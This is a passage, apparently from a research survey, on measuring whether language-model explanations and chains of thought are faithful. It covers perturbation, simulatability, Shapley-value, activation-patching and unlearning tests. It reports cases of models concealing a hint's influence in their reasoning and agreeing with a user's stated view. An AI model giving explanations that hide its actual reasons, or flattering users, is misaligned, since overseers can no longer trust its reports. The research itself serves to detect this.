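They also found that this test and another metric, which averages three checks, classified about half of the explanations differently. But they counted only the explanations in the top quarter of the other metric's scores as faithful. If 75% of the explanations passed the edit test, the two classifications would differ on at least half, even if every explanation in the top quarter also passed.

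This test works better on a chain of thought because the tester edits text that the model had available when it gave the original answer. If the answer changes after an edit, that shows the answer can depend on what the chain says. It doesn't show that the chain accurately explains why the model wrote it. The chains that passed on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint are examples.

### Edits of different strength

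Two tests of this kind may give different scores simply because one makes bigger changes. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rate each edit by how far it shifts the support for an answer:

- 0: the meaning stays the same, or the change doesn't affect the reasoning
- 1: the change might affect the reasoning, but the original answer keeps its support
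- 2: the original answer loses support, but no other listed option clearly gains it
- 3: the support clearly shifts to another listed option

The mistake that led to 6% in the television example would rate a 2. Strength in this sense differs from how much the meaning changes. Calling bacon a vegetable instead of a meat changes the meaning a great deal, but may not matter to the question.

Le and colleagues had a person rate the strength of 96 edits to chains and 96 edits to questions, and compared these ratings with three automatic measures. Ratings by a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, correlated with the person's at about 0.89 for both kinds of edit. The distance between sentence vectors had almost no correlation with the person's ratings. The change in how predictable the text was had a weak negative correlation for chains and almost none for questions. Le and colleagues then rated the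 edits in an existing collection made for research on removing reasoning steps from a model's parameters. Each edited chain in that collection contains one mistaken step. In every dataset, more than half of the edits were weak (0 or 1), and for most models fewer than 10% were strong (3).

To see why this matters, suppose a model changes its answer after 5% of weak edits and 60% of strong ones. A test with 90% weak edits and 10% strong ones gives a score of 10.5%. A test with equal numbers of each gives 32.5%, although the model is the same. Le and colleagues therefore calculate a separate flip rate $FR(s)$ for each strength $s$, the share of edits of that strength that change the answer. Their overall score is the difference between the extremes:

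$$FR(3) - FR(0)$$

To score well, a model must change its answer when the edit supports a different one and keep its answer when the edit doesn't affect the reasoning. The second requirement serves as a control in every test, as paraphrasing did for Lanham and colleagues.

Edits of equal strength can have different effects depending on where they are made. For LLaMA-3 8B on the harder ARC questions, strong edits to the chain changed the answer 29% of the time, while strong edits to the question changed it 84% of the time. One likely reason is that editing one step leaves the question and the other steps intact, and these still support the original answer. Subtracting $FR(0)$ lowers the figures to 24.7 and 68.5 points, so the gap remains. Le and colleagues advise comparing models only on the same type of edit.

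The figures for strong edits to chains are less certain than the rest because there were few such edits and the judge sometimes rated a 2 as a 3. The older results from Lanham and colleagues have a similar weakness because, as Le and colleagues point out, nobody knows whether the inserted mistakes were equally strong on every task. A wrong number in an algebra problem usually changes the result, while a wrong detail about a science question may not, so part of the gap between AQuA and ARC Easy could come from differences in the strength of the mistakes.

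Controlling for strength makes the scores easier to compare, but they still don't measure faithfulness. Le and colleagues claim to measure only self-consistency, because a model whose answers fit its explanations may still have reached those answers in some other way.

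## Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts the model

In the tests so far, a tester edits the question or the explanation and the model answers again. A tester can also leave both unchanged and show the explanation to a reader. If the explanation accurately describes how the model decides, it should help the reader predict the model's answers. The model's simulatability is how well a reader can predict its answers, and the simulatability gain is how much reading the explanation improves those predictions.

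Suppose a reader looks at loan applications and guesses what the bank's model decided. She is right 70% of the time without the model's explanations and 80% of the time with them, so the gain is 10 percentage points.

This test doesn't remove claims from the explanation, so it needs no erasure operator. It works for any prose, as long as there are answers to predict. Rewording "the income is too low" as "the applicant doesn't earn enough" changes the score only if it changes what the reader infers. The reader still has to interpret the text, but she is now judged by whether her predictions are correct.

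### Explanations that give the answer away

The reader may also predict correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation's quality. If the bank's model writes "I am refusing this application because of the income", anyone can predict the refusal. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They don't consider it a fault, and estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer. But leakage makes the reader's accuracy a poor measure of what else the explanation tells her.

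Their correction uses three predictions for each example $i$: from the input $x_i$ alone, from the explanation $\hat e_i$ alone, and from both. Write $\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid \cdot]$ for 1 if the reader predicts the model's answer $\hat y_i$ correctly from the given information, and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking if the reader can predict the answer from it alone, so the leakage indicator is $k_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid \hat e_i]$. The gain is then averaged separately over the $n_0$ examples that don't leak and the $n_1$ that do:

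$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and the reader predicts 70% of the decisions in each group correctly from the applications alone. With the explanations, she gets 100% right in the leaking group and 60% in the other. The plain gain is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 10 = 26 points. The leakage-adjusted score is (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points, because the 10 explanations that don't leak, which mislead her, now count as much as the 90 that do.

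The adjustment can turn a high score into a low one. One of the systems that Hase and colleagues tested wrote its explanations without conditioning them on its answer. On SNLI, a reader with the input and the explanation predicted 93.7% of the system's answers, but its adjusted score was −15.8 points. Human explanations scored 4.3 points on the same dataset.

The correction is only partial, though. In the example, the 30 points in the leaking group come from decisions that the reader couldn't have guessed from the application, and an explanation that only stated the answer would score the same 30 points.

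Deleting the stated answer doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used a language model to remove declared answers from chains of thought, then gave the chains to other models. On medical calculations, agreement between the models still rose from 25% to as much as 66%, including agreement on wrong answers. Evidently, a text can contain an argument that leads other models to an answer it doesn't state, but the first model may not have used that argument.

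### Predicting answers to other questions

Later work remedies this by having the reader predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. In their example, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answers that it isn't.

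They score an explanation in two ways. Let $h(x')$ be the answer that the reader expects to a new question $x'$, let $o_{x'}$ be the model's actual answer, and let $C^*$ be the set of new questions for which the explanation supports any expectation at all. Precision is the share of these expectations that come true:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}]$$

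If the explanation lets a reader predict eight of ten answers and six predictions are right, precision is 0.75. Generality measures how varied the questions in $C^*$ are, as one minus the average similarity $\alpha$ between two of them:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

"Humans do not consume meat" has more general implications than "Muslims do not consume pork". How general an explanation was had practically no correlation with how accurate the predictions it supported were.

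Readers disagree about what an explanation implies. A model might explain that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some readers thought this implied that the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" by comparing lifespans, while others thought it implied nothing about that question because it doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore asked readers whether the explanation logically entails an answer, with common sense allowed. Agreement was still only moderate for factual yes-or-no questions (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and lower for judging which of two replies people prefer (0.27).

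On the factual questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought did no better overall than post-hoc explanations, although only the chains could have influenced the answers. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01 to 0.02), so it measures something that plausibility ratings don't measure. As a rough check of diagnosticity, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

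These figures lack a comparison with readers who hadn't seen the explanation. On yes-or-no questions, someone who knows the subject might predict 80% of a competent model's answers without the explanation.

### A Positive Case for Faithfulness

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supply that comparison. Part of their motivation is that hint tests lose their signal as models stop falling for hints, whereas a model will always change its answer on some related inputs. A reader model sees a question, the answer of the model under test (the reference model) and a related question, and predicts the answer to the related question. It does so once without the reference model's explanation and once with it. If the two accuracies are $\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$ and $\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}$, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

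$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For the loan reader who went from 70% to 80%, this is 0.10/0.30, or a third of the possible improvement. Zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made the reader's predictions worse.

The choice of related questions drew on a criticism of earlier work. Questions that a language model invents can test knowledge instead of reasoning. If a model explains that it judged a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, a reader still needs to know what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs to predict its answer about a pea and a dollar bill. Questions made by changing one concept at a time can describe impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40.

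Mayne and colleagues instead took both questions in each pair from existing tables of data. Six of the seven datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, employees leaving a company, income and bank marketing. For these, they sorted numbers such as age into bands, turned each row into a short description, and paired it with a neighbour, meaning a row that differed in at most two features. They also balanced the correct answers among each row's neighbours. The questions in the seventh, Moral Machines, are about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit, and the questions in each pair differ in who is at risk. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs.

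The 18 reference models ranged from Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters to frontier models of January 2026. Each gave a yes-or-no style answer and an explanation, in random order, and also listed the most important factors. Five smaller or cheaper models served as readers, and their accuracies were averaged. The readers saw the list of factors as well as the explanation, so the score doesn't measure the explanation alone.

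| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain. The table's top two rows show the lowest and highest NSG. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models. Some of the shortfall is because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a reader who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%, while its explanations achieved 35.6%.

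NSG varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for Moral Machines, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30.4%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car stay on course and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

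Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The definition doesn't require that any reader predicted correctly before reading the explanation, so the explanation may not have caused all of these errors.

### Self-knowledge or general information

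A gain could come from general information in the explanation rather than from any special self-knowledge in the model. Any sensible discussion of heart disease, for example, might help a reader predict a sensible model's answer about the next patient. To separate the two, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

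| Family of the reference model | NSG, own explanations | NSG, another model's explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

One pair of explanations shows where the difference comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined, while Sonnet stressed her low salary and junior post for someone of her age and education. The related question gave her a higher degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted she would leave. All five readers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

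Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to self-knowledge. The confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero in every model family, but the differences are only 5–12% of the scores, so another model's explanation of the same answer provides roughly nine tenths of the measured gain. The formulas in the paper's appendix also average the two conditions over somewhat different sets of readers, which might matter for differences this small.

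A model could also have this advantage without observing its own decision. If Sonnet generally associates being an underpaid graduate with leaving, this association will shape both its answers about other employees and any justification it writes afterwards. Its explanation would then predict Sonnet's behaviour better than GPT-5.2's explanation does, even if Sonnet had reached this particular answer in another way.

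### Training models to be predictable

If a reader's success at predicting the model is a usable score, developers can train on it. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020, adding a penalty for leakage. The more stable of their two methods produced a significant improvement in only one of four comparisons.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, report much larger effects for planted hints. Their method works in rounds:

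1. The model answers a question with a hint, writing a chain of thought, and answers the same question without the hint.
2. A reader model sees the chain and the hinted answer, and predicts the answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain to state the hint's influence explicitly, with up to ten attempts to make the reader succeed.
4. Training makes chains that led to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

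A model can score well while still following hints, as long as its chain of thought lets a reader tell when it does. Because hints change only a minority of answers, a reader who never suspected a hint would still be right about most answers. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean of two rates: the share of hint-driven answers that the reader detects (the true positive rate, or TPR) and the share of other answers that the reader correctly clears (one minus the false positive rate, or FPR).

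$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, this rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, detection rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. The low false-alarm rate is important because a model that had only learned to confess every time would have a high one. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model's chain of thought didn't give her opinion as a reason. After training, the model reasoned that eating it was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with her.

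The improvement was mostly limited to hints in favour of an answer, where training Qwen3-235B raised the G-mean from 34% to 72%. For hints against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary related questions, selected so that the reader's own answer differed from the model's. The reader's accuracy on these questions rose by about 2 points, and a test on general exam questions showed no improvement. Training on hints didn't transfer to ordinary questions, or vice versa.

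On two of the four datasets with ordinary questions, the improvement came from the answers instead of the chains of reasoning. A reader who saw only the original answer also became more accurate. Training on predictability can thus succeed by making the model more uniform without improving its explanations. To tell whether the explanations improved, a developer has to compare this reader with one who also sees the reasoning, as Hase and Potts did.

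### The score depends on who reads

Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw parameters are a perfectly faithful account of it, yet no person could predict its behavior from them. Simulatability measures how well a particular reader can predict the model from an explanation.

The five readers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* show how large the effect is. The last column is calculated from the accuracies beside it.

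| Reader | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The two strongest readers gained much less, even after normalisation, although they were tested on a smaller sample. This is partly because weak readers predict too many changes, and explanations reduce that error. When the reference model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% of the time with them. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17% and 12%. Some of the gain therefore came from reminding readers that small differences often don't matter, rather than from information about the reference model.

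People and models also read differently. Hase and colleagues did the reader's task themselves for 600 examples, and their scores for single examples correlated at only 0.29 with those of the trained model that normally did it. Predictions were better, by 12.8 points on average, when the reader and the one being predicted were both people or both models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests both kinds of reader, with and without explanations.

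The usual response is to average over several readers. Mayne and colleagues found that their five readers ranked the 18 reference models similarly (a coefficient of concordance of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement). When they left out one reader at a time, agreement was 0.95, but high agreement is expected because any two groups of four share three readers. Averaging makes it less likely that one reader's quirks decide a ranking, but it doesn't remove the effect of knowledge that all the readers share.

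### True claims that earn nothing and false ones that pay

Suppose every reader already expects a bank to refuse people with low incomes, and correctly predicts 95% of the model's decisions on that basis. If the model truthfully explains that it refused an applicant because their income was too low, these readers learn nothing, and the gain in predictive accuracy is zero. The same explanation would score well with readers who had expected the model's decisions to depend mostly on missed payments. A gain of zero can therefore mean that an explanation is false, vague, or true but unsurprising.

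When GPT-5.2 was given two crashes that differed only in the sex of the victims, it wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because it had to choose. Mayne and colleagues note that their method can't tell whether this explanation was faithful, since that would require asking the model again many times to see whether its choices vary.

A false explanation can score well when the stated reason is correlated with the real one. Suppose the bank's model decides on postcode alone but always cites income. Among 100 related applications, income and postcode point to the same decision in 90, so a reader who believes the explanation predicts those 90 correctly. If she would have predicted 70 correctly without it, the NSG is 20/30, or 67%, far above the average of any model that Mayne and colleagues tested. The true explanation, "because of the postcode", would have scored 100%, but someone who saw only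 the 67% would have no reason to suspect that the stated reason was false.

This limits the advantage of taking related questions from real data, because real data preserves the correlations that allow a false reason to predict the model's answers. Applications that differ only in postcode would quickly show whether the model relies on it, but a bank's files may contain few of them. The swapped explanations are evidence that this problem occurs in practice. Another model wrote each of them about its own answer, yet they still scored an NSG of 28–33%, although some will have happened to fit the reference model too.

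Scores also vary with how the tester chooses the questions. For Qwen3-32B, NSG fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues allowed more features to differ. The model's NSG was 9.4% on questions about social stereotypes, for which a language model wrote the related questions. That is about a quarter of its score in the main experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that users and developers should decide which questions matter to them. This is sensible for a bank that knows what it wants to audit, but two banks that choose different questions can't compare their scores.

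### One score for a whole paragraph

A reader bases her prediction on everything in the explanation. If it contains one real reason and one invented one, her accuracy depends on both, so a good score for the whole explanation doesn't show that either reason is real. Simulatability therefore doesn't meet the requirement that a general metric be specific to one claim.

Related questions that differ in two features make this harder. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained that this was mainly because she was an executive. It predicted the opposite for a divorced Black woman who was otherwise identical. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it omitted something that affected the prediction, but the pair doesn't show which.

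By testing many pairs of questions, a tester can find out which features the explanations handle badly. Mayne and colleagues compared how often explanations were highly misleading when a feature differed between the two questions and when it didn't. In the breast cancer data, the rate was 1.83 times as high when radiation therapy differed. In the income data, differences in race, sex and age had almost no effect. These figures are averages over hundreds of explanations, so they can't show whether a particular sentence in one explanation is true.

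A tester could score the sentence "the income is too low" by giving the reader the explanation with and without it and comparing her predictions. This requires the erasure operator again, and the deleted claim may still follow from the rest of the text. Alternatively, the tester could ask only about applications that differ in income. This is practical when a claim names a feature of the input, but somebody must first read the claim and decide which feature it is about. Claims about background knowledge, or about how the model weighed its reasons, don't name a single feature to vary.

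## Comparing an explanation with the model's internal computation

All the tests so far use only the model's input and output text, so a false reason can pass if it happens to fit the model's answers. Anyone who has the model's parameters can also observe its internal computation, and several teams have tried to compare explanations with it.

### The self-consistency objection

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that existing tests measure self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's own outputs, rather than faithfulness. A tester changes the input and checks whether the outputs are consistent with each other. A model could pass while using one process to answer and an unrelated one to explain, possibly with no shared parameters. They therefore regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient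 for faithfulness. They add that a model may pass only because nobody has yet found an edit that exposes an inconsistency.

They also ran the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, always passed the hint and paraphrase tests and never passed the tests that cut the chain of thought short, replace it with filler or insert mistakes. It hardly ever changed its answer, which counts as a pass on the first two tests and a failure on the other three.

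This disagreement between the tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them score post-hoc explanations and others score chains of thought. Tests can also disagree because each measures a different part of faithfulness.

Siegel and colleagues reply to the objection in an appendix. If a tester changes the input and the model's distribution of answers shifts, she has learned that the model's actual reasoning depends on what she changed, and she can check whether the explanation reflects this. They also warn that looking inside the model doesn't guarantee a robust test. They cite a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that used internal activations to detect when a model gives an answer it "knows" to be untrue. Later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

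The reply seems right about dependence. If inserting "temporary" before "job" turns an approval into a refusal, the decision depended on that word, which is a fact about the process. But explanations usually cover more than dependence. "A temporary job puts the repayments at risk" also describes a step between the word and the refusal. A model that had only learned to associate the word with refusals would respond to the insertion in the same way. To distinguish it from a model that does consider repayment risk, a tester would need to try many more carefully chosen inputs or examine the model's internal computation.

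### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. They consider similar contributions necessary for faithfulness.

The contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the probability of an output when the tester adds the word to a random selection of the other input words. Computing it exactly for $p$ words takes $2^p$ runs of the model, so Parcalabescu and Frank use a random sample of $2p + 1$ runs. For 50 words, that is 101 runs instead of about $10^{15}$.

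They then make the values comparable. Let $\phi_j$ be the Shapley value of input word $j$ for one word of the output. Its contribution ratio is

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

For an explanation of several words, they average these ratios over the words. This gives one list of contributions for the answer, $C(P)$, and another for the explanation, $C(E)$. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

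$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \cos\big(C(P),\, C(E)\big)$$

Suppose the bank's model decides mainly on postcode. The salary, the missed payments and the postcode have contribution ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for its refusal. The model explains that the income is too low, and the ratios for this explanation are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cosine similarity between the two sets of ratios is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46, so the false explanation gets a mediocre score.

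Suppose the model writes "the postcode played no part in this decision". It probably relies heavily on the postcode in the application to write that sentence. If the ratios are again 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is a perfect 1, although the explanation is the opposite of the truth. This is because the calculation only traces the explanation's words back to the input, without taking their meaning into account.

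CC-SHAP has the advantage of needing no judge of meaning. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the measurement three times on seven models, the scores hardly varied, because the contributions were almost equal even when the model wrote a different explanation. They count this stability as a strength compared with the other tests, whose results varied considerably. It is also a weakness in a measure of whether the explanation is true, since a different explanation may make a different claim.

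The objection therefore applies to CC-SHAP, as Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge. They claim only that it comes closer to the model's internals than tests that compare outputs do. Even that is debatable, because calculating Shapley values involves masking input words and recording the model's probabilities, which requires no access to its activations. Across the five tasks, post-hoc explanations scored between −0.27 and 0.26. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the base versions (0.18 against −0.08 for Mistral on e-SNLI), and scores showed no trend with model size.

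### Patching activations

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) still compares the answer with the explanation, but measures contributions inside the model. As a language model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The paper uses activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

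In the loan example, with invented numbers, it works like this:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the application with a salary of 18,000 and refuses with probability 0.90.
2. In the corrupted run, the tester changes the salary to 58,000, and the probability of refusal falls to 0.20.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the changed application again, but the tester replaces the activation at one token and one layer with the one from the clean run. The probability of refusal rises to 0.65.

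The activation's indirect effect is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. In general, if $p_*$ is the probability of an output $y$ in the corrupted run and $p_{*,h}$ is its probability after patching activation $h$, then

$$\text{indirect effect} = p_{*,h}(y) - p_*(y)$$

Repeating the third step for every token and layer produces a grid of effects. Yeo and colleagues compute one grid for the answer and another for the words of the explanation, then take the cosine similarity of the two, which they call causal faithfulness. Unlike CC-SHAP, this measure also reflects which layers mattered.

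They chose to replace words because other ways of corrupting the input produce texts unlike the model's training data. On ComVE, adding random noise to the input made the model give the two possible answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task. Replacing words swapped the probabilities, as intended. They criticize Shapley values for a similar reason, since these are computed from inputs with arbitrary combinations of words missing.

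To support this, they took pairs of statements that differed in only a few words and got different answers. Activation patching gave the differing words more importance than the rest, on average, in nearly 95% of cases. Shapley values did so for both statements in only about half of cases. But the comparison favours patching, because the clean and corrupted runs differ only in those words, so patching is bound to find large effects there. A Shapley value measures each word's contribution to the whole answer, and words that the two statements share can also contribute to the answer.

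Yeo and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on three tasks. The instruction-tuned version had higher causal faithfulness for every size and task. The largest difference was for the 2-billion-parameter model on ComVE (0.44 against −0.06). These scores did not agree well with CC-SHAP scores. On CoS-E, the tuned 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had almost the same causal faithfulness, 0.39 and 0.37, but their CC-SHAP scores were 0.89 and 0.15.

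One CoS-E question is what kind of parents make the happiest child. The tuned 9-billion-parameter model answered "loving couple" and explained that such a couple is most likely to provide emotional support and nurturing. The corrupted input had "action" in place of "parents", and the explanation scored 0.72. This score means that the same positions and layers mattered for the answer and the explanation, but it isn't evidence that emotional support had anything to do with the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank had already pointed out that a model could use the same parameters to produce contradictory outputs, so this overlap can't establish that an explanation is true.

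Patching also requires the replacement to have as many tokens as the original. It can't measure anything that comes before the replaced words, because each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) uses patching to test whether what a model writes later depends on the reasons it has already written. The test uses pairs of texts whose reasons reflect different underlying facts. As the model reads one text, the activations at its reasons are replaced with those from the other, and the model then predicts the first token of the claim that follows. When the replacement came after the first layer, models trained for consistency predicted the claim that matched the patched reasons in 73–89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without this training. So training can make a claim depend on the reasons before it. After a single layer, though,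 the activations probably still mostly reflect the words themselves, so this intervention is close to replacing the text of the reasons.

### Testing the concepts that an explanation names

None of these comparisons tests what the explanation asserts. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, start from its content. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, lists the concepts that the explanation presents as important, and the tester then looks for each concept inside the model that gave the answer. If $c_1, \dots, c_p$ are the concepts and $I(c_i)$ measures the importance of a concept in the model's activations, the faithfulness of explanation $e$ on input $x$ is the share of concepts with positive importance:

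$$F(x, e) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbb{1}[\,I(c_i) > 0\,]$$

They measure importance in two ways. The simpler one only checks whether the concept is present. It suits questions that need an intermediate fact. For example, the director of the film *Persona* comes from Sweden, and the intermediate fact is that the director is Ingmar Bergman. If the explanation names Bergman, the tester uses a method called Patchscopes to turn the activations at the film's title into text. The explanation counts as faithful if "Ingmar Bergman" appears in at least one of the resulting texts.

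Even when the models answered correctly, the decoding method found the right intermediate fact in their activations only 48–65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes took a shortcut, such as associating *Persona* directly with Sweden. In that case, an explanation that mentions Bergman would be correct about the film but unfaithful to the model. The method might also have missed Bergman when the model did represent him. Conversely, a model can represent Bergman without using him to reach its answer, so an explanation that mentions him could be wrongly counted as faithful.

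The second way of measuring importance can detect whether the model uses a concept. For tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, Bhan and colleagues erase the concept from the activations and check whether the probability of the model's answer changes. The table gives the faithfulness scores for correct answers. For the intermediate facts, the score is the share of explanations whose fact was present. For the other two tasks, it is the average share of concepts that had an effect.

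| Model | Intermediate facts | News topics | Legal clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4% | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

Scores rose with size only for the intermediate facts. A figure as high as 96% should also be compared with results for concepts that the explanation doesn't mention. If erasing almost any concept changed the probability, almost any explanation would score well. Basu and Chakraborty use a random baseline for highlights, and a similar one could be used here.

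The method simplifies a prose explanation by reducing it to concepts. For the news and legal tasks, the concepts had to come from a fixed list, and Bhan and colleagues used only explanations whose concepts a simple classifier could detect in the activations. With a list for loans, "the income is too low" and "the income is high enough" might both become "income" and so get the same score, although at most one can be the reason for a refusal.

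### Unlearning a reasoning step

Some claims rest on knowledge that isn't in the input, such as the rule that repayments should stay below a third of income. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove such knowledge from the model's parameters. They take one step of a chain of thought and train the model to make that step less likely, while penalizing changes to its other outputs. The model then answers the question again without writing a chain of thought.

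Zaman and Srivastava state the test formally. Let $M(x)$ be the model's answer to question $x$ without a chain of thought, and $M^{(i)*}(x)$ its answer after unlearning step $r_i$. Then

$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M(x) \neq M^{(i)*}(x) \text{ for some step } r_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model answers without a chain because it could otherwise read the unlearned information in its own text. The test therefore only covers questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain. If writing out its reasons made the bank's model switch from approval to refusal, the test wouldn't apply, even though the chain clearly changed the answer.

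Tutek and colleagues ran the test on four models and four multiple-choice datasets. Unlearning key steps often changed the answer. The models' new chains of thought then supported different answers too, which suggests that unlearning did more than suppress a particular sentence. The steps that mattered most did not match well with the steps people found plausible.

Unlearning the rule about repayments comes closer to removing the claim itself than any edit to the text does. Unlearning makes little sense for "the income is 18,000", because the model reads that figure in the application. It also starts from one wording, so a tester would have to check that the model has also lost "lenders don't like repayments above a third of what someone earns". That check requires a judge of what counts as the same information.

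The answer may also change because training damaged the model more generally. This problem is worse under a definition that counts the whole chain as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer. Suppose unlearning an arbitrary sentence changes the answer 5% of the time. A chain of ten steps would then pass about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), even if none of its steps was especially important. A tester can estimate the rate of such changes by unlearning irrelevant sentences of similar length, or the words of a real step in random order, and then subtract it from the rate for real steps.

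### Erasing a concept from activations

Concept erasure, which Bhan and colleagues use for news and legal texts, is the closest equivalent inside a model to deleting a span of text. It removes a concept from an activation. Deleting "earns 18,000 a year" from the application would leave the salary in a payslip that repeats it, but concept erasure could remove the information from both sources, provided the tester applies it wherever the model represents the income.

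The usual methods are linear. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. Applications with a low income have average activations of (3, 1), and the others have (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (2, 0), and this is the concept's direction. A tester can now do one of two things to the activation of a particular low-income application, say (3.5, 2):

- subtract the difference, which gives (1.5, 2) and makes the application look like one without a low income
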